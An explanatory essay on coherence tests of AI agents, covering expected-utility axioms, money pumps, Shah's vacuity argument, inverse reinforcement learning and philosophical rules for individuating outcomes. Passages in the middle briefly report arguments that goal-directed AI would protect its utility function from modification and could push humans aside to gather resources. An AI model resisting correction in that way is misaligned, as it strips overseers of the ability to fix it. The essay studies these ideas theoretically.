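# Why coherence tests of AI agents need restricted outcome spaces

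## What does a coherence test of an AI agent check?

A coherence test collects an agent's choices and checks them for patterns that no single set of goals could produce. The idea comes from decision theory, which represents a set of goals as a utility function that assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome. An agent's choices are coherent if there is some utility function under which it always picks the option with the highest average utility. Psychologists and economists have long run such tests on people, and more recently researchers have run them on language models.

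Suppose a company lets its AI assistant choose between two jobs at a time. Job A is debugging a program, job B is translating a manual and job C is sorting an archive of letters. The assistant picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each choice is unremarkable alone, but together they form a cycle. If numbers measured how much the assistant valued each job, A's number would have to be greater than B's, B's greater than C's, and C's greater than A's, which would make A's number greater than itself.

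Three choices of this kind can come out in eight ways. Six of these match a ranking of the jobs, one for each possible order of the three. The other two are cycles, which a coherence test checks for.

### Preferences, outcomes and histories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or more worth choosing. Many economists use a thinner notion, revealed preference, which counts an agent as preferring what it picks when it could have had something else. This notion suits machines because it doesn't require deciding whether a language model finds anything desirable. Preferences can also be elicited by asking. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) mostly does this, giving a language model two short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asking which state of the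 world it would prefer. The answers are stated preferences, since the model doesn't receive what it picks. The choices between job offers are revealed preferences, provided the assistant really gets the job it picks.

Tests of revealed preference were developed for consumers with budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces them from Paul Samuelson's 1938 work to Sydney Afriat's 1967 proof, which gives the exact condition under which a finite record of purchases fits a utility function of a standard form. Applying the method to language models requires treating the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the goods. The survey recommends treating the results as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

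An outcome is the result of a choice, described in as much detail as the analyst allows the agent to care about. "The assistant does job A" is an outcome. So is "the assistant does job A on a Tuesday, having turned down job B", if the analyst allows that much detail. The outcome space is the full list of outcomes that a utility function can assign numbers to in a given test. A lottery attaches probabilities to outcomes, such as a 75 percent chance of job A and a 25 percent chance of job C.

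For an agent that acts over time, a state is a description of the world at one moment, and a history is the whole sequence of states and actions. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) calls a history a trajectory. After the third offer, the state may be just that the assistant is sorting letters, while the history also contains the two earlier offers and how the assistant responded. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it could face, even those it never meets.

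### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can represent. Write X ≽ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ~ Y when it is indifferent. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. X, Y and Z may themselves be lotteries. The axioms are:

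- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y for some p from 0 to 1. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any Z and any p above 0, X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference alone.

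Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness. Continuity can also seem wrong, because many people would say they wouldn't accept any risk of death for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that

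X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

EU(X), the expected utility of X, is the sum over all outcomes of each outcome's probability under X times its utility. Decision theorists call this result a representation theorem. It shows that the agent's preferences match those of an expected-utility maximizer, but not that anything inside the agent computes the utility function u.

The utility numbers come from the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose a second assistant, whose preferences have no cycle, ranks A above B and B above C. We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. If the assistant is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C, then u(B) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so a scale from 1 to 5 would put B at 4 and represent the same preferences.

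The theorem takes a set of outcomes as given, and its axioms don't specify what belongs in the set or how finely to divide it. Levine offers complete trajectories as one example of what the set may contain. The mathematics works equally well for an agent that values jobs, one that values the state of the world at midnight, and one that values entire histories. An analyst who wants to know whether the assistant obeys the axioms therefore has to choose the set first, and the same choices by the assistant may violate transitivity under one set but not another.

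### The money pump

The theorem does not cover what happens to an agent that breaks the axioms. The best-known argument that breaking them is a defect is the money pump.

The assistant starts with job A and a small budget, and it would rather keep its money than lose it. A manager offers to replace A with C for one cent. The assistant prefers C to A, so it pays. The manager then offers to replace C with B for another cent, and B with A for a third. The assistant accepts both trades because it prefers each new job to the one it holds. It now has job A again and three cents less, and the manager can repeat the same offers.

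An argument now applied to AI agents was made earlier about a person. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) describe a Mr. S., who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500 and the higher salary when they differ by $1,000, so his preferences are circular. A department head charges him $25 for each swap to a job he prefers. The paper's objection to his preferences doesn't depend on these payments. Whichever job he chooses, he prefers another, so he has no way to choose well among all three.

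The trades work only if each preference is worth at least a cent to the assistant. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holds that a strict preference must come with some margin, however small, so some price is always low enough. Foresight is a harder problem, because an assistant that knows the whole series in advance can see that taking B at the second step would lead it to pay for A at the third. It prefers keeping C to paying more and ending up with A, so it stops at C, having paid one cent for a swap it wanted.

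*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a version that also exploits the far-sighted agent. This time the manager first offers to let the assistant pay one cent to keep A and end the trading. If the assistant declines, the manager will offer to swap A for B for free, and if it declines again, to swap A for C for free. The assistant reasons backward from the last offer, where it would trade A for C. Declining B therefore means getting C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Declining the first offer therefore means getting B, and it prefers A to B even at the cost of a cent. So it pays the cent, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

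### Why test AI agents for coherence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, used losses like these to predict that "sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent". An entry of the same name on Arbital, a website for explaining such ideas, gives his reasoning. Someone willing to pay $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to go on to San Jose and another $50 to return to Berkeley can spend $150 and end up back in Berkeley. Because this waste is easy to see, training or the programmers may remove it, or the agent may notice it and change itself.

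Violating independence also costs money. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a 90 percent chance of nothing mixed into both options, so independence requires the same choice in both. In Yudkowsky's example, the roll of a ten-sided die gives the first pair a one-in-ten chance of coming into play. A person with these preferences pays a penny before the roll to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million option and, if the first pair comes into play, another penny to switch back.

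Yudkowsky expects that humans will be unable to name in advance a large inconsistency that a highly optimized agent will show. He grants that perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has, that inconsistencies might survive if they don't leave the agent worse off, and that the argument might not apply at all to some unusual designs.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that scenarios in which an AI pushes humans aside to gather resources tend to assume a unitary optimizer, with one overriding goal that determines all its lesser ones. The paper contrasts this with evolved creatures, whose values respond to different challenges and often conflict. It also notes that a language model's answers to different prompts, when compared, can seem to imply inconsistent values. Shard theory, proposed by the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, takes a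 similar view of people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values in this theory as context-activated influences on decisions. An overview of the research program, *Shard Theory*, extends the account to trained neural networks. It gives the example of a drinker who alternates between binges and carefully avoiding bars, as different influences prevail. The two views can converge, though. The overview adds that if the influences bargained with one another perfectly, the result would resemble maximizing a blended utility function.

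A coherence test checks whether an AI agent keeps the same values across situations. If an assistant always ranks jobs the same way, an operator who has seen it choose A over B and B over C can predict that it will choose A over C. If its ranking shifts with the situation, that prediction can fail. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue for testing because they regard this kind of predictability as a condition of trust, since an agent whose choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in the next is hard to rely on, even if each choice is reasonable. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether language models merely repeat opinions from their training data or have value systems that shape their decisions.

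Failing a coherence test shows more than passing one. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ask models which of two moral violations is worse, and look for cycles in the answers. They imagine a model choosing among three military targets that judges striking the first worse than striking the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. No single ranking of the wrongs could produce all three judgments, even if the model gives a sensible justification for each. Passing shows less because a process with no moral content could also produce judgments that fit a ranking.

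A cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and then C over A, counts against an agent only if each option stays the same throughout. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) points out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences held at one moment, over outcomes of which only one will ever occur. A test records choices that an agent makes one after another. By the third offer, the agent has already picked A once and may have spent the morning debugging, so the options may no longer be the same.

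Davidson and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 1955. To the objection that a person may reasonably change his valuations over time, they replied that an alternative at one time is a different alternative from the same thing later. Applied to the assistant, this reply splits A into two outcomes, A₁ in the first choice and A₂ in the third, so the choices fit the ordinary ranking A₁, B, C, A₂. But they also saw that if every choice may express a ranking that lasts only for that moment, no series of choices can establish anyone's ranking of more than two things. They therefore treated choices as evidence of a lasting disposition, which means assuming that the disposition and the things it ranks stay the same from one choice to the next. Whether the assistant has contradicted itself thus depends on whether the A it refused in the third choice was the same outcome as the A it chose in the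 first, which its three answers do not show.

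## Why does any behavior maximize some utility function?

Counting job A as one outcome in the first choice and a different outcome in the third made the assistant's cycle coherent. Any pattern of behavior can be made coherent this way if outcomes are divided finely enough. If outcomes may include the agent's own actions, then for any agent there is a utility function that gives the highest score to doing exactly what the agent does. The vacuity objection is that no agent can then fail a coherence test.

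### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave a short proof of it in 2018. He assumes that we know the agent's whole policy, so we can say what it would do next after any history. Let h be a history and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a whole run is the sum of U over its steps. In a run of ten steps, an agent that follows the policy scores 1 at each step, for a total of 10. An agent that departs from the policy scores 0 at each step where it does so, so its total is at most 9. Following the policy therefore maximizes total utility, and the same argument holds for every policy.

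The agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every step no matter how chance events in the environment turn out, so its expected utility is also 10. Because U assigns a number to every history, ranking lotteries over histories by expected utility satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

The assistant that paid three cents in the money pump to get back to job A earns 3 out of a possible 3, because U gives 1 for accepting each trade and 0 for refusing it. The lost cents don't affect the score, since U doesn't depend on money. In the test with three jobs, six of the eight possible results fit some ranking of the jobs, while all eight fit some function of Shah's kind.

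Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. In the discussion under his essay, he settled on a version in which a random-number generator drives the motors. If the generator produces left, left, right, then U gives 1 for a left twitch at the first step, 1 for a left twitch at the second and 1 for a right twitch at the third, so the robot gets a perfect score. If the robot breaks down at noon, U can give 1 for that too. The robot calculates no utilities, and it is hard to see what exploiting it would mean, since it doesn't seem to want anything. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the construction to every object in the universe. A falling stone, for example, perfectly maximizes the function that gives 1 to whatever the stone brings about and 0 to everything else.

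These functions are useless for prediction, because nobody can write one down without already knowing what the agent will do.

As AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes, others had made the observation before Shah. He linked to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues wanted to show that the right reward function could make an AI agent behave as its user intends. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and training pushes the agent toward behavior that collects more of it. Suppose H is the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and the agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. If H is not empty, some reward function makes good behavior optimal. Leike and colleagues found this encouraging,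 though they added that a real system might be unable to represent such a function or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Shah instead took the ease of the proof as a reason to conclude very little from the fact that an agent maximizes some utility function.

### A loophole and its repair

A co-author of that paper pointed out in the comments that Shah's version needs a correction. Adding up the steps works if every run has the same length, but some agents can end a run early.

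In an episode that lasts ten steps unless the agent stops it, a policy might prescribe stopping at step one and, if the agent fails to stop, working until step ten. An agent that follows this policy earns 1 under U, because the episode ends after one step. An agent that does not stop earns 0 for the first step, but it can then follow the policy for the remaining nine steps and earn 9. Maximizing U therefore requires deviating from the policy that U was built to fit.

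The fix is to reward the agent only while its whole history conforms. Once it deviates, it gets 0 at every later step, whatever it does. Stopping at once still earns 1, but deviating and then conforming now earns nothing. Leike and colleagues had avoided the problem by making the reward depend on the history rather than on the latest action alone. Some years earlier, Daniel Dewey had also used whole histories in his work on how AI agents might learn what to value, assigning 1 if every action matches the agent's rule and 0 otherwise. Shah accepted the correction and explained that he had been thinking of agents that never stop.

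Under the repaired function, every course of action earns 0 after one deviation, so returning to the policy is no better than anything else. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a version that fixes this by giving a reward of 0 for the policy's actions and −1 for any others. Returning to the policy after a deviation is then strictly best, because each further deviation subtracts another point. No total can exceed 0, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging the episode. For example, stopping at once earns 0, while deviating once and then conforming for nine steps earns −1. The paper's proof covers policies that depend only on the current state, but one can always include the history in the state.

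Discounting can also ensure that no later gain makes up for a deviation. A commenter proposed a utility function for the twitching robot in which each step counts a third as much as the one before. If the robot deviates at the first step, it loses 1 unit of utility, and all later steps together are worth less than 1/2.

### Agents that randomize and agents that don't care

All these repairs make a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action after the same history, strictly better than any alternative. The result is weaker for a policy that randomizes.

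Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at each step to decide between twitching left and twitching right. If left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, tossing the coin yields 0.5 on average, while always twitching left yields 1. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the two utilities, which is lower than the larger one unless they are equal. So the coin-tossing policy is optimal only if the robot is indifferent between left and right. The construction in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* makes this policy optimal by giving 0 to every action that the policy sometimes takes. But always twitching left is then optimal too, and so is twitching left nine times in ten, so the function doesn't explain why the robot uses a fair coin. Someone who has only the record of a run can still build a function for which exactly those twitches were best, but has to wait until the run is over.

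A second trivial way to make any behavior coherent is to treat the agent as indifferent, with the same utility for every outcome. Every action is then as good as every other, so every policy is optimal, even a random one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy in any environment, and that no series of further experiments can rule it out.

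Even choosing among the three jobs in a cycle is consistent if the assistant is indifferent among them. The payments in the money pump are meant to rule out indifference. If the assistant would rather keep its money but pays a cent to swap A for C, it isn't indifferent between them. A tester therefore has to assume that the agent cares about something before any of its choices can show that it is incoherent.

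### Inferring rewards from behavior

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning met the same difficulty. They try to recover the reward function behind observed behavior, for instance so that a machine can learn a task by watching an expert. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always contains degenerate reward functions, which fit the behavior but reveal nothing about what the agent is trying to achieve. One example is a reward of zero everywhere, and another, if rewards may depend on actions, is a reward for copying the observed policy.

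Both appear in a paper published a year before Shah's essay. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them, given that people often plan badly. The machine then has two unknowns to infer, the person's reward function and the person's planner, meaning whatever procedure turns the rewards into a policy. For any policy, they list three degenerate pairs:

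- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs this policy
- a reward of 1 for the policy's actions and 0 for all others, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for the policy's actions and 0 for all others, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward

The second pair contains Shah's function. Its planner looks only one step ahead, so the loophole about ending an episode early doesn't arise. The third pair has the opposite rewards and fits the same behavior equally well. Someone who eats cake every day may love cake and be good at getting it, or hate cake and always fail to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This goes further than the vacuity objection,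 which assumes that the agent maximizes. Without that assumption, behavior can't rule out any reward function, even if the analyst has fixed the list of outcomes.

People who build such systems therefore add their own requirements. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers rewards from several imperfect demonstrators, and its basic constraints still allow a reward that is the same for every state and action. The paper considers narrowing the choice either by penalizing rewards that make actions no demonstrator took look optimal, or by picking the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately poor policy by the widest margin. The penalty rules out the constant reward, but it doesn't rule out a reward for copying the demonstrated actions, because that reward makes every other action worse.

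### Does knowing the full policy help?

A reviewer of Shah's essay objected that his argument works less well once we specify how a system would behave in situations other than the actual one. Shah agreed that expected utility maximization is not vacuous if we know this counterfactual behavior. This seems to contradict his proof, which assumes that we know the entire policy, including the counterfactual behavior.

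Two buttons are enough to resolve it. Suppose the left button gives the assistant job A and the right button gives it job B. The assistant presses left. Perhaps it prefers A, or perhaps it just presses left. To find out, we ask what it would do if we swapped the buttons and told it so. There are four possible policies:

| Usual buttons | Swapped buttons | Jobs it gets | Fits a strict preference between the jobs? | Fits a utility for button presses in each situation? |
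|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | A, A | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Left | B, B | Yes | Yes |
| Left | Left | A, B | No | Yes |
| Right | Right | B, A | No | Yes |

If utilities attach only to jobs, the counterfactual answer can rule out a strict preference. An assistant that presses left both times gets A in one case and B in the other, so it can't strictly prefer either job. If utilities may attach to the agent's own actions, the answer can't rule out a strict preference, because it only adds another entry to the utility function. The version with 0 and −1 makes any deterministic policy strictly best after every history, including histories that never occur. So Shah's concession is correct when the outcome space excludes the agent's actions, and his proof is correct when it includes them.

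Leaving actions out can also make a test meaningful when the agent moves from one outcome to another. Suppose the assistant can switch to any of the three jobs every hour, and its reward each hour depends only on the job it is doing. Its policy is to cycle from A to B to C and back to A. It has the same three options in every job, so an option that is best from one job is best from all of them. The policy picks a different option from each job, so it can be optimal only if all three jobs are equally good. A reward for following the cycle would make the policy optimal even if the jobs weren't equally good, but it is excluded here because it depends on more than the current job. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identifies policies of this sort, which are optimal only under the degenerate reward.

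A utility function over states can still reward actions if the states include a record of them. If the assistant's computer logs every button press, and the log counts as part of the state of the world, a utility function can reward an entry that reads "left", and all four policies again maximize some utility function. Job A must also count as the same outcome whether or not the buttons are swapped. Otherwise, the outcomes can be relabelled so that every policy maximizes some utility function. For this reason, Shah doubted that it is enough to let the agent value only states of the world. He thought the states would have to be very coarse, recording only the features that people care about.

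### What follows about an agent's goals

Shah used his construction to challenge an argument based on Yudkowsky's prediction that highly capable agents will look coherent. According to the argument, agents that look coherent also look like maximizers of expected utility, and such maximizers are dangerous. The twitching robot is a counterexample to the last step because it maximizes expected utility but is harmless.

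The dangers people have in mind depend on an assumption beyond coherence. Steve Omohundro, for example, argues that AI systems will tend to protect their utility functions from modification, but he starts by defining an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. A second worry is that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. Shah replied by imagining a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest. If a single 0 is mistakenly changed to a 1, for a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, the function is slightly wrong but the only harm is a sore toe. Small errors become dangerous in functions about large matters, and coherence doesn't imply that an agent's utility function is about such matters.

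So if outcomes may include anything, an agent's coherence doesn't show whether it has goals. Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents. He also expected an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to pursue goals in most cases, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. AI Impacts presents the coherence argument as advice that an agent that already cares about things should give them consistent numerical values and maximize the expected sum. Shah did not object to this version, as long as its defenders admit they are assuming that the agent cares about things. The reply that training would remove a preference for pointless twitching also adds an assumption, about how people make AI systems.

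*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's proof but argues that an agent's behavior will seem goal-directed to an observer if treating the agent as an expected utility maximizer is a good way for that observer to model it. Nobody gains anything by modeling the twitching robot this way, because its utility function is just a list of its twitches.

The proof shows only that each policy maximizes some function out of all the functions of histories and actions. A coherence test can still rule out many policies if it requires a function that depends only on which job the assistant gets and doesn't rate all jobs the same, as the buttons example showed. The reviewer who raised the point about counterfactual behavior gave the example of *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims in search of food. If we treat food as a limited resource that the bacterium has to use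 efficiently, coherence theorems imply predictions about how it should swim, and observation could prove them wrong. Shah agreed that such assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system, but he objected to arguing about AI in general without making any.

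## When are two outcomes the same outcome?

Whether a cycle counts against an agent depends on a rule of individuation, which is a rule for deciding when two outcomes are the same. Philosophers of decision theory have looked for such a rule since the early 1990s, mostly with people in mind, and they disagree about whether a good one exists.

### Maurice's cycle

Much of the discussion starts from a case by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and sit at home. Turning them down for Rome doesn't trouble him, since he regards that choice as cultured. Writing X ≻ Y for a strict preference, he has

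home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

The assistant's preferences among its three jobs have the same form, but Maurice has a sensible reason for each of his. One way to defend him is to treat home as two outcomes. Write home(Rome) for staying home after turning down Rome, and home(mountaineering) for staying home after turning down the mountains. Only home(mountaineering) is cowardly, so his preferences are

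home(Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home(mountaineering),

which is an ordinary ranking of four outcomes.

Philosophers call this move reindividuation or redescription. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that it works for anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They can distinguish "A when the alternative is B" from "A when the alternative is C", which gives the ranking A(B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A(C). Davidson and colleagues removed a cycle by splitting A according to the time of the choice. Splitting it by the refused alternative works even for preferences held at the same moment. If an agent has several overlapping cycles, we can label every option with its alternative. Each outcome then appears in only one pairwise choice, so no cycle can form, because every member of a cycle has to appear in two.

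Broome concluded that transitivity is an empty requirement if people may split outcomes however they like. He used this against a view named after David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think rationality permits any preferences, from moderate Humeans, who think it permits any single preference but rules out some combinations, such as cycles. Moderate Humeans can't object to someone preferring home(Rome) to home(mountaineering), or A(B) to A(C), because each is a single preference. But then no pattern of choices between pairs of options breaks the rule against cycles, so the moderate position reduces to the extreme one.

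### Good manners and bad investments

Forbidding all splitting would be too strict. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest whose host offers a choice of two desserts and will eat the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the choice is between the two apples. These choices form a cycle, but few people would call the guest irrational. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, uses the case to show why redescription is often legitimate, because the cycle disappears once the description includes politeness.

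Sen also gave examples that don't involve a cycle. Someone chooses the middle slice of cake from three, but chooses the smallest when the largest is removed. This violates the contraction property, which requires that an option chosen from a larger menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Another person accepts an invitation to tea, but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) notes that the menu plays a different role in each case. The cake eater follows a rule of never taking the largest slice, and needs the menu to know which slice that is. The guest learns something about the host from the menu. Both are consistent if we redescribe the options as "the second-largest slice" and "tea with someone who also serves cocaine".

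Filipović's investor, Herb, is harder to defend. Herb can buy shares in Fiat, Renault or Volkswagen, and his only aim is a high return. But he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, hates buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, and likes buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting Fiat turns this into the ranking

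Fiat(Renault) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat(Volkswagen).

The return on a Fiat share doesn't depend on which other share Herb turned down, so the redescription only hides a mistake. But his choices have the same structure as Maurice's, so a rule that accepts Maurice and rejects Herb has to use something besides their choices.

### Differences that justify a preference

Broome's solution is to give up the Humean view. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires us to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a justifier.

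Herb's preferences are incoherent on either version. If Fiat(Renault) and Fiat(Volkswagen) are one outcome, his preferences still form the original cycle. If they are two, he has to be indifferent between them. But he prefers Fiat(Renault) to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat(Volkswagen), so transitivity requires him to prefer Fiat(Renault) to Fiat(Volkswagen), which he can't do while being indifferent between them.

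What the rule implies about Maurice is less clear. Broome says a fact can be a justifier if it makes the outcome better or worse. Filipović takes this to mean that Maurice's preferences are not cyclic if staying home really would be cowardly. Mamou reads the rule as treating the two ways of staying home as a single outcome, which would make Maurice's preferences cyclic.

Filipović develops the difficulty with a variation on the example. Maurice now expects that if he stays home, he will watch a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to the mountains, but not after turning down Rome. To decide whether that feeling is a justifier, we have to know whether it makes staying home worse, which requires knowing whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two ways of staying home as different. If the feeling counts, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred of certain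 pairings doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings about a refused alternative. If it doesn't count, Maurice has little reason to follow a rule that makes him ignore something he minds.

The philosopher James Dreier raised another objection, which Baccelli and Mongin endorse. There can be a good reason for a preference even if the agent doesn't have that reason. A guest who takes the small apple without any thought of manners may simply be inconsistent, and a defender who cites politeness is attributing to the guest a reason the guest didn't have.

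The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects Broome's restriction. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he imagines an agent who prefers x to y although reason requires indifference between them. She chooses x and would pay to get it. If her utility function can't distinguish x from y, we have to say that she fails to maximize utility when she pays. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that she does exactly what her desires recommend and that one of those desires is irrational. He accepts that any behavior then fits the theory, as in Shah's construction, but sees nothing wrong with that. On his view, expected utility theory describes how goals, beliefs and actions fit together, whatever the goals are. Economists who want to predict what consumers buy need a stronger theory, in which utility depends only on material goods. *Localism in decision theory*, another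 essay on his website, uses the term "localism" for the view that only such local features of an outcome may matter. A coherence test is closer to the economists' project, since it is supposed to rule out some behavior.

### Choices that nobody could face

In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) asks whether decision theory can serve as an account of practical rationality. He hopes that it can, and he wants to keep the Humean view. Under his proposal, Maurice may count staying home as two different outcomes, but he must then accept what his new ranking implies.

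Maurice ranks home(Rome) above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank home(Rome) above mountaineering. He can never make that choice, because if he stays home when mountaineering is available, he gets home(mountaineering). But he can imagine staying home without cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. Dreier calls the answer a non-practical preference. If Maurice would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive.

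The four outcomes form six pairs, and Maurice can face only three of them as choices. The other three are home(Rome) against mountaineering, Rome against home(mountaineering), and home(Rome) against home(mountaineering). If he strictly prefers one outcome in each of these three pairs, there are eight possible sets of preferences, and only one agrees with his ranking. So transitivity rules out some preferences, but only between outcomes he could never be asked to choose between.

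Mamou argues that Dreier's test wrongly fails some agents and wrongly passes others. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for other reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city, and home over Rome because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but nothing suggests that she prefers home(Rome) to mountaineering, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that her relief at not being homesick in Rome is so great that she does prefer home(Rome) to mountaineering. She passes the test, but that preference doesn't explain her cycle.

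Mauricette can be defended by splitting Rome instead of home. Her ranking is then

Rome(mountaineering) ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome(home),

and the question to ask is whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying home, which she probably would. But an examiner has to know her reasons to know which option to split. Mamou considers the reply that one could test every such preference. If we split all three options by their alternatives, we get six outcomes and fifteen pairs, of which only three can ever be real choices. Mamou finds it implausible that a person has to settle so many imaginary comparisons to count as rational.

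Even a complete set of answers wouldn't show that Herb is incoherent. He likes Fiat next to Renault and dislikes it next to Volkswagen, so he can sincerely say that he prefers Fiat(Renault) to Volkswagen and to Fiat(Volkswagen). Filipović objects that Herb's actual choices are still circular despite these extra preferences. Anyone whose choices are circular can add preferences of this kind, so Dreier's rule doesn't exclude any pattern of actual choices.

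### What the agent cares about

Philip Pettit, another philosopher, proposed that two outcomes are different if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Mamou illustrates this with John, who would like to see a film tonight although it would disappoint his mother, so the same evening has one property that he desires and another that he doesn't. Pettit thinks that properties motivate people, and that decision theory's account of those properties has to be based on our everyday understanding of each other.

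People usually explain apparent inconsistencies by describing the outcomes in more detail. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each day. If the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices are consistent only if she is indifferent between them. But her flatmate knows she isn't, because she would have chosen the same drink each day even if he had misplaced it. He also knows that she prefers the taste of coffee and had an important meeting on the second day, for which she wanted to stay calm. So the outcomes have to include the caffeine and the meeting, and to cover other mornings they may have to include how much coffee is left or whether she is in a hurry. Thoma argues that attitudes toward such detailed outcomes come at least partly from a few simpler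 attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee. If so, someone who knows the simpler attitudes can predict future choices.

Pettit's rule handles Maurice's case easily, since he wants to avoid cowardice. It also allows Herb's distinction, since he minds whether his Fiat shares came at the expense of Volkswagen. One could exclude properties that only describe the alternative, but Filipović shows that Herb can get around this. Suppose whenever he compares an Italian company with a German one, he expects the Italian one to do worse because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War. His reason is now a fact about Italy, but it affects his ranking only when the alternative is German.

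Filipović thinks every rule based on the agent's own interests has this weakness. An agent that ranks Fiat in two different places has some reason for doing so. If the agent's reasons also determine what counts as a separate outcome, that same reason will make Fiat count as two outcomes, and the cycle will disappear.

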